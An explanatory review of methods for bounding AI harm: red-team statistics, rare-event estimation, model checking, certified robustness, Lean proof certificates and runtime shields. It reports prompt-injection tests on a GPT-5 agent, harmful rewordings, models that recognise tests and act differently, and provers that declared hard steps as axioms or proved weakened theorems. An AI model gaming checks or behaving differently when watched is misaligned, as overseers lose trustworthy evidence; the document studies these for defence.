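*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful responses, should change an assessor's beliefs. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, uses the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench as an example. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. If the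 higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is half that, even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate. These figures assume roughly independent trials, so 520 prompts written from a few templates count as fewer than 520 trials.

The same interval works for components that guard a model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* applies it to language models that screen requests for attacks.

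In this 2026 paper, the upper bound applies to the share of attacks that the guard misses. For example, a guard that misses none of 300 attacks has a miss rate of at most about 1%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If the developer tried 50 versions of the guard's instructions on the same 300 attacks and kept the best, that version's result would partly reflect luck. Dividing the permitted 5% error by 50 corrects for this and raises the bound to about 2.3%.

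### Adding up the harmful branches

When harm is rare, plain sampling gives an uninformative lower bound of zero on its probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give a method for computing a lower bound above zero. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model supplies the probability of each branch, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

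A harm classifier checks each partial answer. Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows, so the whole probability of that branch counts as harm. Suppose a model has a 0.02 probability of starting its answer with "Well" and then a 0.05 probability of continuing harmfully. That branch contributes 0.001. If the search finds a separate harmful branch with probability 0.0002, the total is 0.0012. Unexplored branches can only add to this sum, so the true probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.0012. This bound has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on random sampling.

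The search uses the model's internal activity to expand the branches that look most likely to become harmful. If the search is poor, the bound is smaller but still holds. The table gives the results of seven experiments with six prompts, since both models in the bomb rows got the same one. The sampler used a temperature of 1, which does not sharpen the model's probabilities, and considered only the ten most likely tokens at each step. Both methods could generate 1,000 tokens, and the intervals for sampling are 95% confidence intervals.

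| Model | Subject of the prompt | Interval from plain sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosive, for an authorised user | 0 to 26.4% | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosive, for a bomb | 0 to 5.2% | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi hacking | 0 to 9.2% | $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 0 to 10.2% | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
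| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosive, for a bomb | 0 to 6.4% | $1.3 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank robbery | 2.4% to 20.7% | $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi hacking | 0.6% to 16.1% | $5.2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

In the second experiment, the probability of harm is between 0.00004% and 5.2%, a range of five orders of magnitude. The upper bounds are loose mainly because 1,000 tokens cover few complete answers. A bound of 26.4%, for example, corresponds to about 12 answers, all harmless. In the last two rows, harm was common enough for plain sampling to find it, and sampling gave a lower bound millions of times higher than the tree search did. The tree search is therefore useful only when harmful answers are too rare to turn up in a sample.

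Each bound holds for one prompt, one sampler setting and one harm classifier. In most of these experiments, the classifier was a list of forbidden words, which also flags harmless or useless answers, such as one that listed the explosive as an ingredient of itself. When the sampler chose from 20 tokens instead of ten, the bound for Llama 3.1 8B on the bomb prompt rose from $1.3 \times 10^{-17}$ to $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Either the wider setting allows a harmful branch that the narrower one excludes, or the first search missed a harmful branch.

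A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a result of $10^{-17}$ may mean either that harm is extremely rare or that the search missed harmful answers that are much more likely. The method also produces a list of harmful answers with their exact probabilities, which developers can use to retrain the model.

### Estimating rare behaviours

Developers often need a best estimate more than a guaranteed bound. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how often a particular token is a model's most likely next token when prompts are drawn at random. If the probability is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples almost always contain no example, so a tester cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$ by sampling alone.

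One solution is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered one with probability 0.1. Each appearance of the answer then counts as 0.001 of a failure. In 500 samples it appears about 50 times, which gives an estimate of $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$. With plain sampling, it would appear about once in 10,000 samples.

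The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the plain-sampling estimates came from 10,000 samples per request, so they cannot confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and it can miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces.

Another solution is to split a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, one in ten of those leads to a much longer one, and so on for six stages, the probability of reaching the last stage is one in a million. At each stage the program keeps the most extreme cases and generates variations of them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive answers.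 The method needs only prompts and answers, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. However, a random procedure assembled the prompts from tokens, and the estimates varied substantially with the procedure. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ on transformers with one to four layers. Their own method had less bias, while an older one tended to overestimate. They point out that a safety auditor may prefer the older method, because an underestimate can hide a danger.

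In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure the probability of harm for each test prompt, fit a curve to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, about a third of the forecasts of the worst prompt were too low.

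### Failures over many steps

An agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, can fail at any step. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of failure over a whole run. It usually models the agent as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. The probability of each move depends only on the current state.

Suppose a working system fails at each step with probability 0.01, finishes with probability 0.19 and otherwise continues, with probability 0.80. Let $f$ be the probability that it ever fails. It either fails now or continues and faces the same situation again, so

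$$f = 0.01 + 0.80f, \qquad f = \frac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.05$$

A model checker such as PRISM sets up and solves one such equation for every state. It can also compute probabilities over a limited number of steps. In this example, the probability of failure within ten steps is about 4.5%. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the technique to generated text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests states that record facts about an agent, such as whether it has authenticated or exceeded its budget.

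The calculation is exact, but for a learned system somebody has to estimate the transition probabilities, usually by counting transitions in logs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps and turned the stove on at 31 of them. The estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%.

Errors in these estimates cause errors in the result. If an engineer sees ten failures in 1,000 working steps, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate per step runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the chance of finishing is fixed at 0.19 per step, the probability of ever failing is then between about 2.5% and 8.8%.

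The problem is worse for systems that take many small steps. Suppose that at each step the system fails with probability 0.0001 and finishes with probability 0.0019, so that it again fails in 5% of runs. If the true failure probability per step is 0.001 higher, it fails in 37% of runs. In the original example, the same error would raise the share of failed runs only from 5% to 5.5%.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated car whose state they recorded ten times a second. Errors could grow by a factor of between $10^7$ and $10^8$, and the number of samples needed for a formal guarantee increases with the square of that factor. They collected only 30 runs per scenario and do not claim a guarantee. Their learned chain still gave a warning before every violation in the seven scenarios they report, although at the least strict setting the lead time ranged from 0.01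 to 15.84 seconds. So a learned chain can give useful warnings even if its probabilities are too uncertain for a safety case.

A language model agent also reads its whole history, so its next move may depend on more than the current state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a procedure that tests whether including the previous state improves the prediction and compares the fitted chain with held-out runs. On seven sets of controlled runs, the predicted share of runs that succeeded by a given step differed from the observed share by at most 5.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare designs, but the error can be as large as the 5% failure probability in the example. The procedure has not yet been tested on raw runs from standard agent benchmarks.

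### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain the kind of robustness guarantee that verifiers prove by calculation. The program adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top answer has probability at least $p$ under the noise, with $p$ above one half, no change to the input shorter than

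$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the most common answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The reason is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was.

A tester cannot observe $p$ directly, but the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower bound. If the network recognises a stop sign in all 1,000 noisy copies, $p$ is at least 99.47% with 99% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about $0.5 \times 2.56 = 1.28$.

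The method makes no assumption about the network's structure, so it works for networks too large for a verifier to handle. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, for changes up to length 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a second network to remove the noise before classification. In a photograph with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a change of length 0.5 could alter one value by 0.5, or all of them by 0.0013, about a third of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

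The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, so the developer has to deploy that system and run the network many times for each answer. It also covers only whether the answer is stable, not whether it is correct, so a smoothed network may consistently mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction addresses correctness by returning a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether borrowers will repay. It scores 99 past loans that it did not use to train its software. Each loan's score is one minus the probability that the software assigned to the actual outcome. The bank uses the 90th smallest score, say 0.7, as a threshold. For a new borrower, it includes in the set every outcome to which the software assigns a probability of at least 0.3.

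If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however bad the software is, though worse software produces larger sets. When the set contains both "repay" and "default", the bank can pass the case to an employee, so that a person controls the decision in the most uncertain cases.

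The 90% is an average over cases. If one group makes up four fifths of the borrowers, the set could contain the right answer for 99% of that group and for only 54% of the rest. A bank that wants the 90% to hold for a particular group has to calibrate on that group separately, which requires enough past loans from it.

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted the method to language models in 2024. Their system breaks an answer into separate claims and removes the least certain ones, using a threshold set on examples that people had checked. It could guarantee an 80% to 90% probability that everything left was correct, while keeping most of the original text.

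### Changed inputs and adaptive adversaries

The sampling bounds, the forecasts and conformal prediction all assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Wing includes this assumption in the verification task as the data model $D$. An attacker can break it by choosing the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times, without designing the rewordings as attacks. The most harmful rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of harm from about one in eight million to 28%.

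One approach is to test a model on many wordings of a question and predict the worst case among new wordings. Angell and colleagues did this with some success, using 30% of 7,725 rewordings to predict results on the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original questions probably had rewordings in both parts. Their result is therefore only weak evidence of how well the method works on new kinds of questions. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

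An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0001, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. An operator can reduce this to about 1% by limiting each user to 100 attempts, as long as the attacker cannot open many accounts.

The lower bound of Nazeri and colleagues holds under both kinds of attack. An attacker free to use any prompt can do at least as well as with the tested one, so the bound also holds in the worst case. However, it is of little use to a developer who needs an upper bound.

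The usual way to handle uncertain probabilities in a Markov chain is to replace each one with a range and have the model checker compute the worst case. If the failure rate per step in the first example could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.02, the system fails in at most 9.5% of runs. This bound holds as long as the true rates stay within the range, but an attacker may push the system into states that never appeared in the logs.

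Of these methods, only randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows everything about the network. It also needs no assumption about future inputs, since the program can compute a radius for each new input as it arrives. However, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than that radius. A sticker on a road sign can easily change the image by more than that, and rewording a text does not correspond to a small numerical change.

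Conformal prediction fails when a recession changes which borrowers repay. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the prediction sets after each error and narrowing them after each success. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target even if the data change in arbitrary ways, but the operator has to learn the true outcome soon after each prediction. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

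Kaur argues that adaptive testing can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and a team could measure its own only by attacking models already known to be safe or unsafe. More testing also does not help if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. A thousand safe answers may then all result from the model recognising that it is being tested, and the Clopper-Pearson bound, which treats them as independent samples of normal behaviour, no longer applies.

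## Checking the answer instead of the model

Some researchers leave the model unverified and check its answers instead, because a model that recognises tests can make a sampling bound worthless but cannot get a false theorem past a correct proof checker. The model writes its answer in a formal language, together with a proof, and a small trusted program accepts or rejects the result. Finding the proof may take hours, but checking it usually takes far less time.

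### From a sentence to a checked proof

Much of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant. People and models write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's language in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Suppose a language model claims that the bank's software never refuses an applicant whose debt ratio is 30% or less. Somebody first has to turn this sentence into a formal statement, a step called autoformalisation when a program does it. With the bank's formula, the statement and its proof could look like this:

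```
theorem low_debt_approved (d p : ℝ) (hd : d ≤ 3/10) (hp : p ≤ 1) :
    0 ≤ 2 - 4*d - p/2 := by
  linarith
```

The first two lines state that for all real numbers $d$ and $p$, if $d$ is at most 0.3 and $p$ is at most 1, the score is at least zero. The last line calls a routine that looks for a proof by combining inequalities, here the upper limits on $4d$ and $p/2$.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "integer" in an ordinary programming language. The routine must construct such a value, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that it has the right type. As with a verifier that writes out its proofs, a bug in the routine cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

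A proof can pass this check with parts missing. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean accepts the statement and only prints a warning. An author can also declare any statement to be an axiom. The last step is therefore to audit the assumptions with a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so an auditor looks for any others.

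### Certificates for answers and actions

Most answers from a language model are not theorems. Proving in Lean that a diagnosis is correct, for example, would require a formal model of medicine. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), Koomullil proposes certifying the calculations around the model instead. The work is a single-author preprint from the company Ascendr, and no other group appears to have repeated its tests.

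One of its certificates covers answers based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and another scores how strongly the documents support or contradict each claim. A gate releases the answer only if the documents support enough of it and contradict very little. In an invented medical example, a system recommends a blood thinner in an answer made up of 12 claims. The documents support 11 of them, which carry 92% of the weight. The twelfth claim is that the patient's kidney function, 22 ml per minute, is within the drug's range, but the label sets a minimum of 25. This contradicted claim carries the other 8% of the weight, which is over the 5% limit, so the gate blocks the answer. Lean proves that the gate followed its rule, taking the scores as given.

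Koomullil tested the gate on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers, and a program inserted contradictions into 300 of them. A panel of three language models confirmed 264 of these contradictions, and the gate caught them all. It also blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers.

The 6.4% depends on a lenient support threshold of 0.50. At 0.90, the threshold that Koomullil first registered, the gate blocked 22.7% of the unaltered answers. GPT-5 was on the panel and also scored the claims for the gate, so the test favoured contradictions that GPT-5 can detect. A plain check that used only the contradiction scores caught 97.7% of the contradictions and blocked 4.4% of the unaltered answers. The full gate caught six more contradictions than the plain check and wrongly blocked four more answers. The difference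 comes from a stricter rule, which ordinary code could apply just as well. Lean adds a record that an outsider can recheck in about a second without the model, its prompts or its parameters. Koomullil has not measured the cost of producing this record but estimates it at up to 5 to 20 times that of an ordinary answer.

Koomullil calls the assumptions that Lean cannot prove "oracles" and declares them as axioms, so that they show up in the audit. There are five:

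- The rewordings used to test a search system keep or change the meaning as labelled.
- The scores for support and contradiction are right.
- The list of claims is equivalent to the original answer.
- The stated confidence in each reasoning step is no higher than the true probability that the step is correct.
- Repeated samples from the model are independent.

The gate relies on the scores and the list of claims. If the scoring model misses a contradiction, Lean will correctly prove that the contradicted weight is below the limit, and the gate will release the wrong answer. It will also release an answer that agrees with a false document. The rate of these errors must again be estimated statistically. Even for contradictions like those in the test, catching all 264 shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1.4%.

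Another certificate concerns search systems that turn a query into an embedding. It relies on a theorem that applies only when edits that change a text's meaning move its embedding further than edits that preserve the meaning. Of 209 short questions, 30% met this condition with one embedding model and 20% with another. Of 64 longer paragraphs, all met it with the first model and 63 with the second.

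Koomullil adapts Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct, to agents. The operator writes a precondition for each action. For example, the agent may delete a file only if the user owns it, it is more than 30 days old and it is in a permitted folder. The language model proposes an action, and a small program, a kind of shield, carries it out only if Lean confirms that the precondition holds.

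Koomullil tested the gate with a GPT-5 agent in an isolated file system. The plan was to mislead the agent with hidden instructions, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The gate blocked 12 of these actions (67%), and a list of forbidden command patterns blocked 5 (28%). Neither blocked any of six harmless actions of the same kind. The gate missed its registered target of 95%, and with so few actions the 95% confidence intervals overlap (44% to 89% for the gate, 11% to 50% for the list).

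The six actions that got through did not break any rule. Five were deletions under a rule that allowed five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other action moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on age. The audit would not have revealed this gap. These certificates rest on no axioms because the operator's rules enter the proof as definitions, and a definition that leaves something out does not appear on a list of axioms. Koomullil likewise points out that a proof without axioms guarantees that the kernel checked the property correctly, but not that the property is the right one.

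### Checking causal derivations

Causal reasoning has its own formal rules, so a program can check it in a similar way. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, which tests whether a language model's formula and a reference formula express the same quantity, given a causal graph (a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which). It uses the ordinary laws of probability and the do-calculus, three rules that Judea Pearl published in 1995.

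In the bank's case, let $A$ be approval. $P(A \mid p)$ is the approval rate among applicants who live in a given kind of postcode, while $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(p))$ is the rate that would result if somebody set the postcode on every file. Suppose wealth affects both where people live and how much debt they have. The two rates then differ, because applicants in poorer postcodes also have more debt. Among applicants with the same debt ratio $d$, however,

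$$P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(p), d) = P(A \mid p, d)$$

The do-calculus allows this exchange if deleting all arrows out of $p$ leaves $p$ and $A$ independent given $d$. The only remaining connection runs from postcode back to wealth, then to debt and on to approval, and holding $d$ fixed blocks it. The other two rules give the conditions for adding or removing an observation in a formula, and for adding or removing an intervention.

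A program that compares text would mark the right-hand formula wrong if the reference answer was the left-hand one. DoVerifier applies every permitted rule to the model's formula, then to each result, until it reaches the reference answer or a step limit. He et al. used it to mark four small models' answers to questions from CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark. The table shows the share of answers each method marked correct.

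| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

DoVerifier recovered about 86% of the Mistral answers that exact matching had rejected, but only about a sixth of those from Llama Instruct, which already wrote most formulas in the expected form. The GPT-4o column shows the risk of using a language model as the checker. GPT-4o must have rejected at least 22% of all Llama Instruct's answers even though they matched the reference exactly.

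DoVerifier also recognised the formulas as equivalent in every one of more than 10,000 artificial pairs. This mainly shows that the program works as designed, because He and colleagues had generated the pairs with the same rules that it applies.

When the program identified which causal rule a model's formula seemed to break and prompted the model again, accuracy rose from 73% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84% to 87% for Gemma. He et al. did not test how much a second attempt would help without the feedback. They also note that some frontier models already score close to the maximum on CLadder, so showing the method's value for those models would require harder problems.

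DoVerifier's main gap is that it does not check the causal graph. In these tests, the models wrote the graph as well as the formula. If a model left wealth out of the bank's graph, the rules would make $P(A \mid p)$ equal to $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(p))$, and a valid derivation would give the wrong result for the actual bank.

### Programs and company policies

Software suits this approach well because a person can specify what a program must do and leave the code and the proof to a model. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested how often language models could write a program that provably meets a given specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose checker finds many proofs by itself, on 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and on 27% in Lean. The problem sets differed between the three, and the results predate the models of 2026.

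The specification still needs care. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. In *Research with AI Agents* (2026), Lotz and Wenzel observe that human oversight of software is moving from reviewing lines of code to defining the criterion, for example by asking whether an agent's test checks the right thing.

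Amazon sells a similar check for company policies under the name Automated Reasoning checks. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. A model also translates the chatbot's answer, and a solver determines whether the rules imply it. If the policy limits refunds to 30 days and the chatbot promises one after 45, the solver finds the contradiction. The check can give the wrong result if the translation has changed a rule, for example from "30 days from delivery" to "30 days from purchase".

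### Correct proofs of the wrong claim

With all of these methods, the formal statement may not express what the person meant. Suppose the bank asks a language model to prove that an applicant's postcode never changes the decision. The claim is false, as the applicant with a debt ratio of 41% shows. The model could instead prove it only for applicants with a debt ratio of at most 37.5%. This narrower claim is true because the software approves all of them, and Lean accepts the proof without any unusual axiom. If the bank then announced that it had a verified proof of equal treatment, the announcement would be wrong even though the proof is correct.

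*Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose new theorems about causal inference, formalise them and prove them in Lean. In one run, an agent declared the difficult steps to be axioms, and the code compiled. In another, a model changed a hypothesis and proved a weaker theorem than the paper claimed. A model could also define "fair" as a condition that is always true. It could then prove any system fair, and only someone who read the definition would notice.

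Tan and Syrgkanis's system automatically rejects code with leftover `sorry` marks or added axioms. It checks the rest by back-translation, in which language models put each formal statement into ordinary language and compare it with the intended claim. In the bank's case, the back-translation would include the words "with a debt ratio of at most 37.5%", which were not in the original request. Two more models then compare every statement again without relying on the first review. Of 144 runs, 14 ended with an accepted result.

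Tan and Syrgkanis did not estimate how often this audit makes mistakes. They cite a study in which language models acting as reviewers accepted fabricated papers up to 82% of the time. Comparing two statements is a narrower task than judging a paper, so the audit may do much better. But a language model wrote both the informal claim and the formal statement, so there was no human version to compare them with.

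Another remedy is to formalise a sentence several times and accept it only if a solver proves the versions equivalent. In 2025, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness above 99% with this approach on their policy benchmarks, meaning their system almost never declared an invalid statement valid. The benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, two formalisations that are each wrong in 10% of cases are both wrong in only 1%. But if the model misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way every time, both are wrong in the same 10%, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

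Retries weaken an audit by a language model, just as they help an attacker. If the audit passes 5% of misstated theorems and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 such theorems is 64%. Retries don't make the kernel more likely to accept an invalid proof.

The remaining check is human review. A person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are often far shorter than the proof. On the public leaderboard run by Lean, people review each new problem statement and a program verifies the submitted solutions. Researchers also discover failed formalisations through human review. Tan and Syrgkanis cite a 2026 case study by Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent in which proofs with no gaps still failed expert review. Such failures typically come from a definition that is too narrow or a hypothesis that nothing can satisfy.

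### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, but that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

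For the other results, readers depend on conventional review, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases because of their statements or hypotheses. Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a wrong sign, but it cannot check whether a hypothesis is the intended one.

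All ten results in OpenAI's August batch came with Lean proofs, and Quartz reported a `sorry` count of zero as a sign that every step was verified. A zero count rules out steps skipped with `sorry`, but not added axioms, which need a separate check, or a misstated theorem.

How much reading a certificate saves depends on the statement. The best-known October manuscript proves, in 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch. A mathematician who reads those nine lines and trusts the library can accept the result without reading the full proof, though probably without understanding why it is true. The startup Axiom tries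 to provide both assurance and understanding. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), it publishes papers that pair a proof for human readers with one that Lean can check.

Even a complete certificate records only the justification of a result, not how the model found the proof, which approaches failed or what in its training led it there. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Such summaries may not faithfully reflect the model's computation. The certificate would be equally valid if a different model or a person had produced the same proof.

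An operator can use the checker to control which outputs to accept, but not to find out what to change in a model that keeps producing bad ones. The lack of an account of how the model computed its answer matters more in decisions about people than in mathematics. Even if the bank attached a valid Lean proof to its letter about the debt guideline, the applicant would not learn about the effect of her postcode.

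## Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

An agent acts in many steps, and some of them, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so a shield checks each action before it takes effect rather than only the final answer. This does not require a proof about the model that proposes the actions, so a shield can work with models far too large to verify formally.

### Building a shield

Engineers often write a shield's rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Suppose a bank uses a language model agent to write to loan applicants, under the rule "no message leaves the organisation before approval". In LTL this is

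$$\neg\,\mathit{send}\ \ \mathbf{W}\ \ \mathit{approve}$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until". The formula holds if nothing leaves before an employee gives approval. It also holds if approval never comes and nothing ever leaves.

A program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and changes state. This one has three states and starts in "waiting". From there, an approval moves it permanently to "approved", and an outgoing message moves it permanently to "violated".

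A shield that used only the automaton could block a direct email to an applicant, but it would miss actions that cause a violation later. The engineer therefore adds a model of the environment, in this case the mail server. Once the agent schedules a message, the server may release it at any moment, and the agent cannot recall it. An employee may give approval at any moment or never.

The automaton and the mail server together have five states: waiting or approved, each with or without a scheduled message, and violated. The program finds the states from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the server and the employee do. It starts with every state except "violated", then removes any state in which every action could take the system outside the remaining states. It removes "waiting with a scheduled message" because the server may release the message before approval comes. The program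 repeats this check until there are no more states to remove, which leaves three. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are among these three states.

| Proposed action | Approval so far | Possible next state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a draft to a colleague | No | Waiting or approved, nothing scheduled | Allow |
| Schedule the letter to the applicant for 5 p.m. | No | Waiting with a scheduled message | Block |
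| Schedule the letter to the applicant for 5 p.m. | Yes | Approved with a scheduled message | Allow |

The shield blocks the second action because, after taking it, the agent could no longer prevent a violation if approval did not come. The action does not itself break the rule, since nothing leaves until 5 p.m. and approval might come by then.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced this method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Their program computed a game with 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids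 opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so 93 is the highest level at which the valve can open and the tank is certain to stay below 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shielded agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as modelled. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the environment, behaving as modelled, could then force a violation. Neither proof depends on how the agent works. In a simulation of a car circling a block, the unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The car's shield took two seconds to compute because its model of the environment was very coarse, recording only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

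Real sensors also report late. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends shields to this case and tests them in a driving simulator. If the car's reported position is one step old, the shield has to allow for every position the car could have reached since.

### Blocking above a risk threshold

A shield that guards against every possible behaviour can stop a system from doing anything useful. For example, a pedestrian could step in front of a parking car at almost any moment, so the car might never move. A probabilistic shield instead computes the probability that each action will lead to a violation, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. It computes these probabilities from a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state.

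Suppose the risk of a collision on a dry road is 0.1% if the car brakes, 0.4% if it keeps its speed and 6% if it accelerates. A limit of 1% rules out only acceleration. On ice the three risks might be 3%, 5% and 20%, and the same limit would rule out all three actions. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. If the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, the car on ice may brake or keep its speed. On the dry road, the same rule would allow only braking, because keeping its speed is four times as risky. An engineer could combine the two tests and allow any action that passes either.

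Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, which builds up over a long run. Errors in the estimated probabilities also cause missed violations or false alarms, as with ProbGuard's learned Markov chain.

### Handing over to a simple controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple one before the situation becomes dangerous. Lui Sha described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Engineers verify only the simple controller and the monitor, so the complex controller can be an unverified neural network.

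A delivery robot, for example, might drive at up to 2 metres per second and brake at 1 metre per second squared. At top speed it needs $2^2/(2 \times 1) = 2$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every half second, the robot can travel another metre before the next check. The monitor therefore has to trigger the brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 3 metres away.

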